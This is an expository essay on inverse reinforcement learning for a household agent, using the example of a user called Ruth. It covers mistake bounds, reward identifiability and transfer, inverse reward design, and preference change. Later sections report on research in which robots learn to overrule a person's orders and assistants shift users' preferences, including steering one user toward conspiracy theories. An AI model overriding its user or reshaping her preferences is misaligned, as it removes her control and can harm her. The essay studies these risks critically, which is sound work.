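With ε = 0.1, the formula allows about 102 mistakes for 3 features, 1,065 for 10 and 10,000 for 30. Requiring more precision raises the limit much less than adding features does. With ε = 0.01, the limit for 10 features is about 1,571. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit holds however many chores the agent does. The limit is still high. If Ruth gave the agent three chores a day and it failed at every one, it would take almost a year to make 1,065 mistakes. If the agent had no features and treated each of 1,000 states separately, the limit would be about 14 million.

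Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an opponent uses the binary search against the agent, asking about one feature at a time and setting the task reward so that the remaining range is centred on zero. The agent has to act before it sees the answer, so it is wrong about half the time. The factor d arises because each answer concerns only one feature, whereas one demonstration provided an answer for every state when the agent designed the tasks. The constants in the proof are small, so it guarantees only 5 mistakes for 10 features and ε = 0.1. The upper and lower limits were therefore far apart in 2017.

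These results assume that Ruth reveals a complete policy, or at least how often it would visit each state. More realistically, she would show one run of the task, starting from the exact point where the agent went wrong, since a fresh start might never reach the problem. Because one run also depends partly on chance, the agent averages a batch of corrections before it makes a cut. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by roughly 1/ε², or about 100 when ε is 0.1.

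### Few mistakes do not mean that θ is known

After one correction, the agent in the example estimates the value of noise at −0.47, while the true value is −0.6. If the next noisy job has a task reward of 0.55, the agent values it at 0.08 and does it. Ruth would slightly prefer that it didn't, but her loss is only 0.05, so she says nothing. The estimate could stay at −0.47 forever. The agent's estimate for waste is still zero because no chore has tested it.

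In an extreme case described by Amin and colleagues, the same task comes up every day, so the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again while learning almost nothing about θ. The limit on mistakes also doesn't restrict when they happen, so an agent that has made breakfast perfectly for a year may still have most of its mistakes ahead of it.

We could conclude from the agent's record that it knows θ only if no possible task could make it err again. Its guess would then be within ε of the true value on every feature. But the agent can't bring this about while others choose the tasks.

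The authors also consider an agent that can vary the task reward but not the environment. If all the available options are equally noisy, no task reward can reveal what quiet is worth to Ruth. They measure the variety of the options by a number called the spread, which is zero when some combination of features is the same for every option. With K options, the agent can eventually reach an error of at most

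ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread

With 9 options and a spread of 0.5, for example, the error is at most 4ε. A household agent can therefore learn more from ten varied chores than from a hundred similar ones.

### What two environments can reveal

Ruth's breakfast and her tidying are two environments that nobody designed for learning. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when demonstrations from two such environments determine the reward. They describe several experts who share one reward function, but the mathematics also covers one person in several settings. Their model assumes that the person chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

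In one environment with |S| states, the agent can assign any long-term value to each state and still find a reward that fits the behaviour. That leaves |S| unknowns. Two environments have 2|S| unknowns, but the same reward must explain both, which gives one equation for every state and action. Write Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² for the tables of transition probabilities under action a, γ₁ and γ₂ for the discount factors, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

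[ I − γ₁Tₐ¹  I − γ₂Tₐ² ]

and stack the blocks into one matrix M. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank(M) = 2|S| − 1

The rank of M is the number of independent equations. If it is one less than the number of unknowns, only the constant is undetermined. If the two environments are identical, the two halves of M are the same and the rank is at most |S|, so Ruth's second breakfast in the same kitchen adds no information. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. But random environments differ in every detail, unlike rooms in a flat, so this result may not carry over to a home.

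If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, nobody can recover the full reward, however many environments the agent sees. This is consistent with the result of Amin and colleagues, which leaves only a constant undetermined, because their definition covers all conceivable tasks, including ones where Ruth could stop the rain. Her agent loses little by this, because how much she dislikes rain as such never affects a choice it could make for her.

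Rolland and colleagues therefore add a weaker condition that is enough for carry-over. Suppose the agent has seen environments 1 and 2 and must act in environment 3. If watching the person in environment 3 would reveal nothing more about her reward, then any reward that fits the first two will produce an optimal policy in the third. In symbols, where M₁₂ is the matrix above and M₁₂₃ its extension to three environments,

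rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|

An experiment tested this in a 400-state grid where wind pushes the walker around. Four environments with different winds were enough to compute the right policy under new winds, even though the reward could never be identified from them.

This condition is close to what Ruth needs. In principle, her agent could check before its first shopping trip whether it has learned enough from breakfast and tidying, and ask her if it hasn't. But it would need the transition probabilities for shopping in advance and a description of all three chores using the same states and actions, neither of which is easy to get.

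Known features also help here. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. But given that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

### Tighter bounds since 2025

Several recent papers study online inverse linear optimization, a problem closely related to the 2017 one. The learner sees a menu of options, recommends one, and then sees what the person chose from the same menu. It never observes the person's weights or the size of its error.

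In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026), the agent chooses each recommendation by a weighted vote among many candidate reward functions. After Ruth makes her choice, the agent deletes the candidates that rate it as poor and doubles the weight of those that rate her choice, but not the agent's, as good enough. The same vote includes candidates with strict standards and candidates with tolerant ones. The number of mistakes larger than ε is then at most of order d·log(1/ε), the same order as the 2017 lower bound. For 10 features on the 2017 scale with ε = 0.1, the theorem gives an upper bound of 64 mistakes, compared with 1,065 from the ellipsoid bound.

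The difference affects the choice between one agent and separate tools. Take the earlier example of eight chores and ten seemingly general preferences, and treat each preference as a feature. For ε = 0.1, the limits are:

| | Features | Ellipsoid bound | Voting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate tools | 8 × 12 | 12,300 | 608 |
| One agent, all 10 hold everywhere | 26 | 7,500 | 160 |
| One agent, 4 of the 10 depend on the chore | 54 | 33,800 | 328 |

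The ellipsoid bound grows with the square of the number of features, so in the last row it is lower for separate tools. The voting bound grows in proportion to the number of features and is lower for the single agent in both rows. Both bounds limit the worst case, so they don't predict how many mistakes a real agent would make. But they show that the single agent's apparent disadvantage in the last row came from the looseness of the ellipsoid bound.

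The voting method is far too slow for use in a kitchen, since with 10 features it needs about 10¹⁸ candidates at the relevant tolerance alone. Within weeks, faster methods appeared with guarantees on the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. The method in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. A first correction about waste therefore moves the estimate much further than a fiftieth correction about noise. An AI system called Cogentic, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the paper's main result from a single prompt.

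The total loss in their bound is proportional to d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered this to the order of √d, which is the best possible, but without a practical algorithm. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached the same order with a fast algorithm. The learner discards an old entry in its record once its estimate has moved far from where it was when the entry was made. If the person's weights and the options all have length at most 1, the total loss stays below 13√d, however many tasks there are. For 10 features, that limit is about 41, and a single bad recommendation can add at most 2 to the loss.

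Even if the total loss is finite, the agent can keep making tiny errors forever. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves that the agent makes only finitely many errors, however small, when options come in whole units and the person always has a unique best choice. Shopping partly fits these conditions. Ruth buys muesli in whole packets, but she may well not care which of two similar packets she gets, in which case she has no unique best choice.

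The fast methods have another advantage in a home. They choose an estimate of what the person wants before receiving the menu, so Ruth could inspect that estimate. Dewasurendra's and Sakaue's methods may make recommendations that don't follow from any single estimate.

### What the theorems assume about Ruth

All these mistake and loss bounds assume that θ is fixed. If Ruth's tastes change, her new θ may lie in a region that the ellipsoid algorithm has already discarded. Gupta and colleagues' method never rules out any value, so it might recover better from a change, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

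The 2017 results also assume that the agent knows the task reward, R. Suppose the agent sweeps one evening because it thinks vacuuming has a task reward of 0.3. The reward is actually 0.8 because guests are coming, so Ruth wants it to vacuum despite the noise. The agent follows the algorithm correctly but concludes that noise bothers her less than it thought, and it discards every value below −0.47, including the true one.

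R must also add to θ without changing it, so that a unit of noise bothers Ruth equally in every chore. Her attitude to price breaks this rule. The agent can treat "price of cat food" as a separate feature, as in the last row of the table, but only if it knows to do so.

This is part of a larger assumption, that the designers have supplied every feature that matters. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learner might find the features itself. It pools the behaviour of many people with different rewards in the same environment, on the assumption that a few shared patterns, in different proportions, account for all their choices. The learner then has only a few numbers to estimate for each new person. In Ruth's case, it would learn from other households what people tend to care about, and then from her how much she cares about each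 thing. The method needs people whose surroundings work in the same way, which is more plausible for commuters on one rail network, an example from the paper, than for people in different flats.

The original theorems also assume that Ruth's demonstrations are optimal. If she is tired and demonstrates something she doesn't really want, the resulting cut can exclude her true preferences, as *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) notes. Recent work has weakened this assumption more than the others. Cai and colleagues need only that her choice is at least as good, by her own standards, as what the agent recommended. The loss then compares the agent's recommendation with what she did rather than with the best she could have done. Dewasurendra allows worse demonstrations and adds a term to the bound proportional to their total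 shortfall. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), the extra term grows only with the square root of that shortfall, though the bound as a whole also rises slowly with the number of rounds. All these results bound the agent's loss in the tasks it meets, but they don't guarantee that the reward it infers will transfer to a new task.

Finally, in the 2017 model, Ruth has to notice errors, because she judges every chore and demonstrates only after a mistake. In the newer models, she never has to judge the agent's work, but the agent sees her own choice every time. For shopping, that could mean correcting the agent's list before it places the order. For tidying, it could mean tidying the flat herself, which defeats the purpose of having the agent.

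### Joining repeated tasks to assistance games

In these models Ruth simply does what is best for the chore at hand, whereas in an assistance game she could teach on purpose. Amin and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning used only one environment and so left the reward undetermined. They suggested combining it with their own use of many tasks.

Neither of two recent assistance-game models splits the reward into a lasting θ and a task reward Rₜ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten in earlier work, but it draws a goal at the start of each episode, and no part of the goal is designed to carry over. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient learning methods for both the person and the assistant, but it indexes the person's private state by round, so that state can change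 between rounds.

We can model all of Ruth's chores as one long assistance game, with θ as the hidden parameter and the current chore as part of the state. In theory, the agent would again need only its current belief about θ. But that result assumes that both players can compute an optimal joint strategy for the whole sequence of chores, and Ruth won't do that. A more useful theorem would show how many mistakes she could prevent by occasionally making her preferences obvious, as the person in the paperclip example did. If eight chores share a θ, one such lesson could help with all of them.

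## How knowledge from earlier tasks can mislead

If Ruth's agent uses what it learns about her in eight chores, one mistake about her preferences can spoil all eight. The agent may be mistaken because it has watched her too little, because its earlier chores never involved something that matters in a new one, or because her preferences have since changed. The damage depends partly on whether the agent still defers to her when she objects.

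### A reward that fits two chores and fails in a third

The rank condition in the previous section assumes that the agent knows exactly how a person behaves in two environments. Ruth's agent has seen only some of her mornings, so at best it can find a reward function that nearly explains what she does. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show with a small example that such a reward function can be badly wrong.

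The example has two states and two actions. The person earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. She doesn't always take the best action, so the model includes a bonus for varied behaviour. In the first environment, she ends up in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever she does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

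Suppose the agent concludes the exact opposite of the truth, that being in state 1 gives the person a reward of −1. This fits the first environment perfectly, because her actions there don't affect which state she ends up in. In the second environment her actions have only a tiny effect, and the misfit shrinks in proportion to β, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

In a third environment, she can choose between staying in state 0 and moving to state 1, where she then remains for good. With her true reward, she moves with a probability of about 79% at each step. An agent that acts on the inverted reward moves with a probability of about 4%. Averaged over the two possible starting states, it earns 4.81 less than the roughly 16.2 she could have had. (The paper's formula puts the choice in state 1, but its figure of 4.81 belongs to a choice in state 0, as described here.)

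In Ruth's flat, state 1 might be having company. At breakfast she is usually alone, whatever she does. When she tidies, her neighbour usually drops in, and keeping the door shut makes a visit only slightly less likely. Neither chore gives her much chance to show that she likes company, so an agent that believes she dislikes it can explain her behaviour in both almost perfectly. When the agent takes over the shopping, it has a real choice between a delivery left on the mat and a trip to the market with the neighbour, and it orders the delivery nearly every week.

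Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave the person's behaviour there unchanged, such as the adjustments with Φ described earlier. These sets are flat, like planes, and any two of them share at least one line, made up of the changes that add the same constant everywhere. The rank condition depends only on whether they share anything else. The finer measure is the second principal angle, α, which is the angle between the two sets once the shared line is set aside. In the example, α is close to zero when β is small.

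If the recovered reward makes her behaviour in both environments optimal to within ε̂, then the agent's loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(α/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the size of the problem and on how varied her behaviour is. At right angles, sin²(α/2) is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is about 0.0076, so the guarantee is 66 times weaker. The agent could compensate by fitting her behaviour 66 times more closely. But the number of demonstrations their algorithm needs grows with the square of the precision, so it would need about 4,300 times as many. For Ruth's agent, watching one more kind of chore would be far cheaper than watching more breakfasts.

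The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of chores than for predicting losses, because its constants are enormous, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge. With the settings of the two-state example, just two of the factors in those constants multiply to about 2 trillion. The researchers' simulations do support the general pattern. A learner watched two experts cross a windy grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and then had to cope with a south wind or with rearranged controls. The stronger the winds, the more the two experts' environments differed and the better the learned reward carried over.

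They also prove that what an agent learns from watching only one environment carries over, with some error, to environments that are similar enough. What Ruth's agent knows about her breakfasts should therefore carry over better to a new kettle than to a new chore.

In principle, an agent with a reasonably accurate model of how each chore works can compute these angles and tell whether two chores count as two pieces of evidence or nearly as one. If it doesn't know how much Ruth can influence her neighbour's visits, for example, it can't tell that it has learned little from them.

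### When the same action has new results

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about changed environments. They let the reward depend on both an action and what it leads to.

Their illustration is a grid with a slippery floor. A step to the right is equally likely to land the walker one square straight to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. A step to the right averages 1 under both, so the walker behaves the same way. On a dry floor, where a step always lands straight ahead, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

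A general lemma covers any action whose outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment than in the old one. Any reward function that explains the old behaviour can be changed to give the action any expected value in the new environment, while still explaining the old behaviour equally well.

The proof uses two equations. Suppose Ruth's shop often runs short, so an order for seeded rolls brings rolls half the time and a baguette half the time, and the agent has worked out that the order is worth 0.2 to her. If rolls are worth x and a baguette is worth y, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.2. A new shop sends rolls 60% of the time and a baguette otherwise. The same order could be worth −1 there if some x and y satisfy both the first equation and 0.6x + 0.4y = −1.

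0.5x + 0.5y = 0.2

0.6x + 0.4y = −1

The solution is x = −5.8 and y = 6.2, so Ruth would have behaved the same way at the old shop if she hated rolls and loved baguettes. The equations have a solution for any target value, as long as the two shops differ at all.

This is compatible with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result that knowledge carries over to similar environments, because they limit how large the rewards can be and let them depend only on the state and the action. If the new shop sent rolls 51% of the time instead of 60%, the false explanation would need x = −59.8 and y = 60.2. A designer who assumes that nobody feels that strongly about bread can rule it out. With such a limit, small changes in the environment do only small damage, but the limit comes from the designer's judgement and not from anything Ruth did.

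The same problem arises when the agent plans further ahead than the person it learned from. Suppose that visiting the market on the way home brings an extra reward of 18 and the next leg of the trip brings an extra penalty of 20. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so the agent can't tell from her behaviour whether they exist. An agent that plans for her with a factor of 0.95 counts them as a net loss of 1, and may skip the market for no reason that she would recognize.

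Ruth's own mistakes can also mislead an agent, and Skalse and Abate work out which false assumptions about those mistakes an agent can make and still learn what she wants. If it assumes that she always acts optimally, any error in that assumption can lead it to the wrong preferences. A common alternative is to assume that she picks better actions more often, with a parameter for how noisy her choices are. If the environment stays the same, an agent that assumes this still finds the best policy as long as her most frequent action in each situation is the best one. It can misjudge how noisy her choices are and still rank all policies correctly. But if Ruth usually has toast for dinner because she is too tired to cook, and usually wishes she had cooked, the agent will wrongly learn that she prefers toast.

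### What never came up before

So far the agent has had ambiguous evidence, but it may also have none. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot is deployed, it encounters lava. The function doesn't penalize lava because Alice never thought of it, so a robot that follows the function literally drives straight in.

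Their remedy is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and to read it in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Write w̃ for the weights Alice wrote, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the average amount of each feature (grass, dirt and so on) that the robot would encounter in training if it followed w̃. Then

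P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

Here β measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. Z(w) corrects for reward functions that would score every behaviour highly, and P(w) is the prior, what the robot believed beforehand. The robot can approximate this calculation by treating the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as β demonstrations and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

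The training environment contained no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w). Reading Alice's reward function therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Ruth's instructions can mislead the agent in the same way. Suppose she tells it to throw out anything past its date, meaning food in the fridge. While tidying, the agent finds an expired passport that has sentimental value and contains a valid visa. If it follows the instruction literally, it will throw the passport away. An agent that remembers the context of the instruction knows that Ruth was talking about food, and that nothing in the fridge could have shown how she feels about documents.

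Inverse reward design also covers clues that matched in training but may not match later. In one of the paper's test environments, one sensor classifies some squares as the target and the other classifies them as grass, although the two always agreed in training. The literal robot relies on the sensor that Alice happened to use, whereas the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize. Similarly, if Ruth's nut-free muesli has always come in a blue box, her agent can't be sure whether she cares about the blue box or the lack of nuts. When the shop has a blue box with hazelnuts and a red one without, the agent should look for a nut-free muesli in a blue box.

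The robot may still walk through the lava even if it is uncertain about what lava is worth. Suppose each step scores −1, the route through the lava takes three steps, and the way around takes five. If the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, the lava adds zero on average, so the robot prefers the short route, at −3, to the long one, at −5. It goes around only if it gives extra weight to bad possibilities. For example, if it judges each route by its worst case, the short route scores −13 and the robot takes the long one.

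Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their inference with risk-averse planning of this general kind. In their simulated Lavaland, the agent avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings.

Risk aversion needs a starting point, though, and somebody has to choose it. Consider the passport again, with two theories of what Ruth wants.

| | Bin the passport | Leave it | 
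|---|---|---|
| Theory A: she wants a clear desk | 1 | 0 |
| Theory B: she wants to keep the passport | −10 | 0 |
| Worst case | −10 | 0 |
| Theory B with 20 added to both options | 10 | 20 |
| New worst case | 1 | 0 |

With the original numbers, the cautious agent leaves the passport alone. If we add 20 to both options under Theory B, the agent throws the passport away, even though the change doesn't affect how Ruth would behave if Theory B were true. The previous section treated such constants as harmless, which is correct for an agent with one estimate of θ. But they can change what an agent chooses when it compares worst cases across several theories, and observing Ruth can't determine what the constants should be.

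The natural fix is to give one default option a value of zero under every theory and measure everything else against it. For tidying, "leave it where it is" is a sensible default. The equivalent for shopping, "buy nothing", would leave the cat without food. "Buy what Ruth bought last time" works better for shopping, but a new chore has no earlier choice to copy. The agent will need a different default for each chore, and its designers or Ruth will have to supply them.

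The agent's designers also have to choose how new something must be to count as lava. A supermarket is full of things the agent has never bought, and if it avoids them all, Ruth will never get anything new. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes the dependence on prior beliefs explicit, since its only assumption about the true reward is that the agent has a workable prior over the possibilities. The agent has only that prior to guide it on anything earlier chores didn't involve. The designers could base the prior on a model of people in general, like Drexler's, and let the agent ask Ruth when a mistake would be serious, since a question about a passport takes her only a few seconds to answer.

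### A person who is still finding out what she likes

All this assumes that Ruth knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the assistive version, the person learns from the payoffs she receives, and a robot tries to help her. The robot sees which options she chooses but not the payoffs.

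Suppose Ruth is choosing between two new coffees. Coffee A gives her a good cup on 80% of mornings and coffee B on 60%. If she asks for the same coffee after every good cup and switches after every bad one, she drinks A two-thirds of the time and gets a good cup on about 73% of mornings. If she instead tries each coffee five times and then sticks with whichever gave her more good cups, she picks A about three times in four. This more methodical approach is better for her when she is on her own, because it gives her a good cup on about 75% of mornings in the long run.

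The ranking reverses when an agent is watching. The agent can tell from the fickle Ruth's order each morning whether yesterday's cup was good. It can count the good cups for each coffee, work out that A is better, and serve it every day, which raises her rate to 80%. The methodical Ruth's orders show only which coffee she settled on. The agent can't tell whether she was unlucky and settled on B, so her average stays at 75%.

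Chan and co-authors' most surprising finding is that someone who does better than another person alone may do worse than that person with help, because her choices reveal less about her experiences. An agent that treats the fickle Ruth's coffee orders as expert choices would conclude that she likes variety, and might start varying her muesli too. So a household agent should be slow to apply anything it learned while she was still experimenting to other chores. It could also ask her whether she liked the coffee.

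### An agent that shapes what it learns

Ruth may also change her mind for good, and an agent that is present in every chore may be part of the reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. In their model, θ changes over time, and its next value depends partly on the agent's action:

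P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ means everything about a person's state of mind that affects how she judges events. The problem with this broad definition is that one event can have several values, depending on which θ is used to judge it.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, corrupting him raises the total as soon as it plans more than two steps ahead. No policy is best by the standards Bob holds both before and after the change, because he would first want the system never to show him the theories and later want it to continue.

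The household version is milder. Suppose Ruth likes choosing her own dinner. Letting the agent decide lowers her satisfaction by 2 in the first week, but then she gets used to it, and every later week scores 1 higher than when she chose. From the fourth week, an agent that adds up her satisfaction has a higher total than if it had let her keep choosing. Now suppose that relying on the agent also makes her easier to please in tidying and shopping, which adds another 1 a week for each. The total is then higher from the second week. The more chores the agent does, the more it can gain from a single change in her, even if nobody designed it to influence her.

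Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps only partly. An agent that looks one step ahead has no incentive to influence a person gradually for a later payoff, but it also ignores delayed costs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them distrust the recommendations later. Similarly, a household agent that considers only tonight's dinner might serve pizza too often.

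They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth as she ends up | Ignores every objection she had along the way |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she was at the start | Holds her to views she has outgrown |
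| Natural shifts | Ruth as she would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping her change for the better, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | Ruth at each moment, but the agent may not alter how her preferences develop | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Ruth now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later costs and makes the agent less capable |
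| Privileged reward | One chosen version of Ruth | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Ruth that she could become | Often permits only inaction |

By default, a household agent would learn θ for a while and then act on it, and the initial-reward objective is the closest to this. Under this objective, the agent gains nothing by making Ruth easier to please, but it will steer her back if she changes her mind. It can also push her away from her original preferences. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps him working as a poet anyway.

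Learning θ again every few months wouldn't necessarily fix this. Once the agent has accustomed Ruth to set menus, she will truthfully say that she likes them. Her answer will confirm the old entry in her user model, even though the agent helped create that preference.

ParetoUD, the paper's proposal, lets the agent influence a person only if every version of her would prefer the result to having no agent. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other policy improves on for every version. An agent that finds Ruth's lost glasses passes. One that weans her off sugar might fail, because the Ruth who loves sugar would object. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The paper concludes that a neat solution may not exist, but that acceptable assistants may still be possible, because people help friends who are changing all the time, and do it acceptably, without a theory of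 how.

Several of the eight objectives compare the agent's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In a home, this comparison gets harder over time. After an agent has been involved in every chore for two years, nobody knows what Ruth would have been like without it. She could occasionally do a chore by herself, which would at least show what she chooses when the agent isn't arranging the options. The user model could also record whether she formed each preference before or after the agent took over the chore. Both steps would make the agent's influence easier to notice, though neither would remove it.

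The paper's examples are deliberately tiny, and the agent in them already knows how Ruth's mind will change. A real agent would have to learn that too. If she stopped buying coffee, it would have to consider whether she had gone off it, was trying to give it up, or had noticed that the agent always buys it for her.

### Confidence and obedience

Ruth's best protection against all these errors is being able to tell the agent to do something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how this protection changes as the agent learns.

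As in an assistance game, only the person knows θ. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. She is more likely to give an order the better it is, but she sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's model of her is right, it can get her more reward by inferring θ from her orders and doing what seems best than by always obeying.

The gain comes entirely from disobeying Ruth, because a robot that follows every order can do no better than her orders. Suppose one action is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and she is as error-prone as the person in most of the paper's simulations. She then orders the better action about 62% of the time, so an obedient robot achieves an average value of about 0.62 per order. A robot that knows θ achieves 1 by overruling her the other 38% of the time.

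In the simulations, the robot mostly obeyed at first, but obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it judged best. If its model is correct, Ruth should want this, because the orders it ignores are mistakes. But after a year of watching her, a robot that has misunderstood her is as confident as one that has understood her.

This confidence becomes a liability when the agent's model lacks a feature the person cares about. Suppose its model of shopping includes price but not the cat's health. Ruth's cat is ill, so she orders a special food that costs 1 more than the usual brand but is worth 3 more to her. The agent sees only the higher price, assumes the order is a mistake, and buys the usual brand. Ruth loses a net benefit of 2 each time. In the simulations, robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and they could do worse than robots that simply obeyed.

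An agent can't learn a preference that its scoring rule can't represent. Suppose the agent scores portions of porridge by size, at −1 for small, 0 for medium and 1 for large, and multiplies this score by a weight that it learns from Ruth. A positive weight makes large the best portion, a negative weight makes small the best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal, so medium is never the single best choice. However often Ruth asks for a medium portion, the agent treats her request as a mistake.

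Irrelevant extra features have the opposite effect. They made the simulated robot more obedient, and it still eventually gained the full advantage of acting on its own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few. With extra features, a machine would learn Ruth's preferences more slowly, since the mistake bounds in the previous section grow with the number of features. The delay may well be worthwhile for a machine that handles her medicine, but less so for one that folds her towels.

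### Giving way in a new chore

A general-purpose agent that pools what it learns across chores also carries its confidence from one chore to the next. By the time Ruth first asks it to shop, it has seen two months of breakfasts and may be nearly certain about her attitude to waste, noise and price. But those breakfasts don't show whether its model includes the features that matter for shopping. The agent may overrule her on the first trip, whereas a new shopping app would start by deferring to her.

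Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot starts with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it finds the θ that best explains that order alone and checks whether the ordered action would be the best choice under that θ. If the model is adequate, nearly every order should pass. If many fail, the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were.

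They tested this on a single task, but the method would suit a household agent that repeated the test in every new chore. If Ruth orders medium portions in four of her first ten breakfasts, only six orders pass, so the agent should keep doing as she says at breakfast. Even if it passes there, it should still go through the trial period in shopping. Ten orders per chore is a small burden, but they may not include the unusual order that exposes the gap, such as food for a sick cat.

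The agent can also become less confident over time. The simulated person's θ never changes, so every order makes the robot surer. An agent could instead assume a 2% chance each month that any given preference has changed. If it is 99% sure that Ruth wants quiet before seven and sees no further evidence, then after a year it should be only about 78% sure. An order to vacuum at half past six would then seem less like a mistake and more like a sign that her preference has changed.

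The agent in the paper can also only obey or overrule, while an agent in a home could ask. It could tell Ruth that the special cat food costs more than usual and check that she means to buy it. Asking keeps most of the benefit of catching her slips, and the agent learns about the missing feature when she mentions the vet. It would have to limit such questions to cases where the stakes justify them, or she would stop answering.

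The agent should obey a few orders without weighing them against its estimate of θ. When Ruth says "stop", it is better off stopping, because it may have just started something its model can't represent. Even this has exceptions. Milli and colleagues mention a self-driving car that shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark that cites their paper, concerns disobedience on ethical grounds, which is different from overruling Ruth about her porridge.

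None of these measures settles whether the agent should follow Ruth's earlier or later wishes when they conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If Ruth does the same with biscuits, the agent must disobey one of her orders. It could ask her in advance how to handle a change of mind. She might, for instance, want it to wait a day before lifting a ban she imposed on herself. If the agent itself talked her into the biscuits, obeying her new order does not correct any error.

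## Simulated agents that learn across tasks

The theorems suggest that an agent learns more about Ruth from a few different chores than from many similar ones. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a simulated robot arm.

### A common-sense reward for a robot arm

Glazer and colleagues split the reward into a task reward and a common-sense reward, much like θ + R. The task reward covers the chore itself, such as taking out the rubbish. The common-sense reward covers how a robot should behave during any chore, such as handling delicate objects carefully and closing cupboard doors. They prefer a reward to a list of prohibitions because some concerns are a matter of degree. For example, a robot should waste less electricity without refusing to use any.

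The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button on a coffee machine. Glazer and colleagues made up two very simple common-sense rewards. One favoured moving the gripper at a target speed, and the other keeping the total size of the motor commands near a target. Neither depends on the particular task, so both should be easy to carry over to other tasks.

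The learning method trains two neural networks against each other. One controls the arm, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the arm's movements from an expert's. The first network gets more reward when the arm's movements are more like the expert's. As the arm improves, the discriminator must learn to detect subtler differences.

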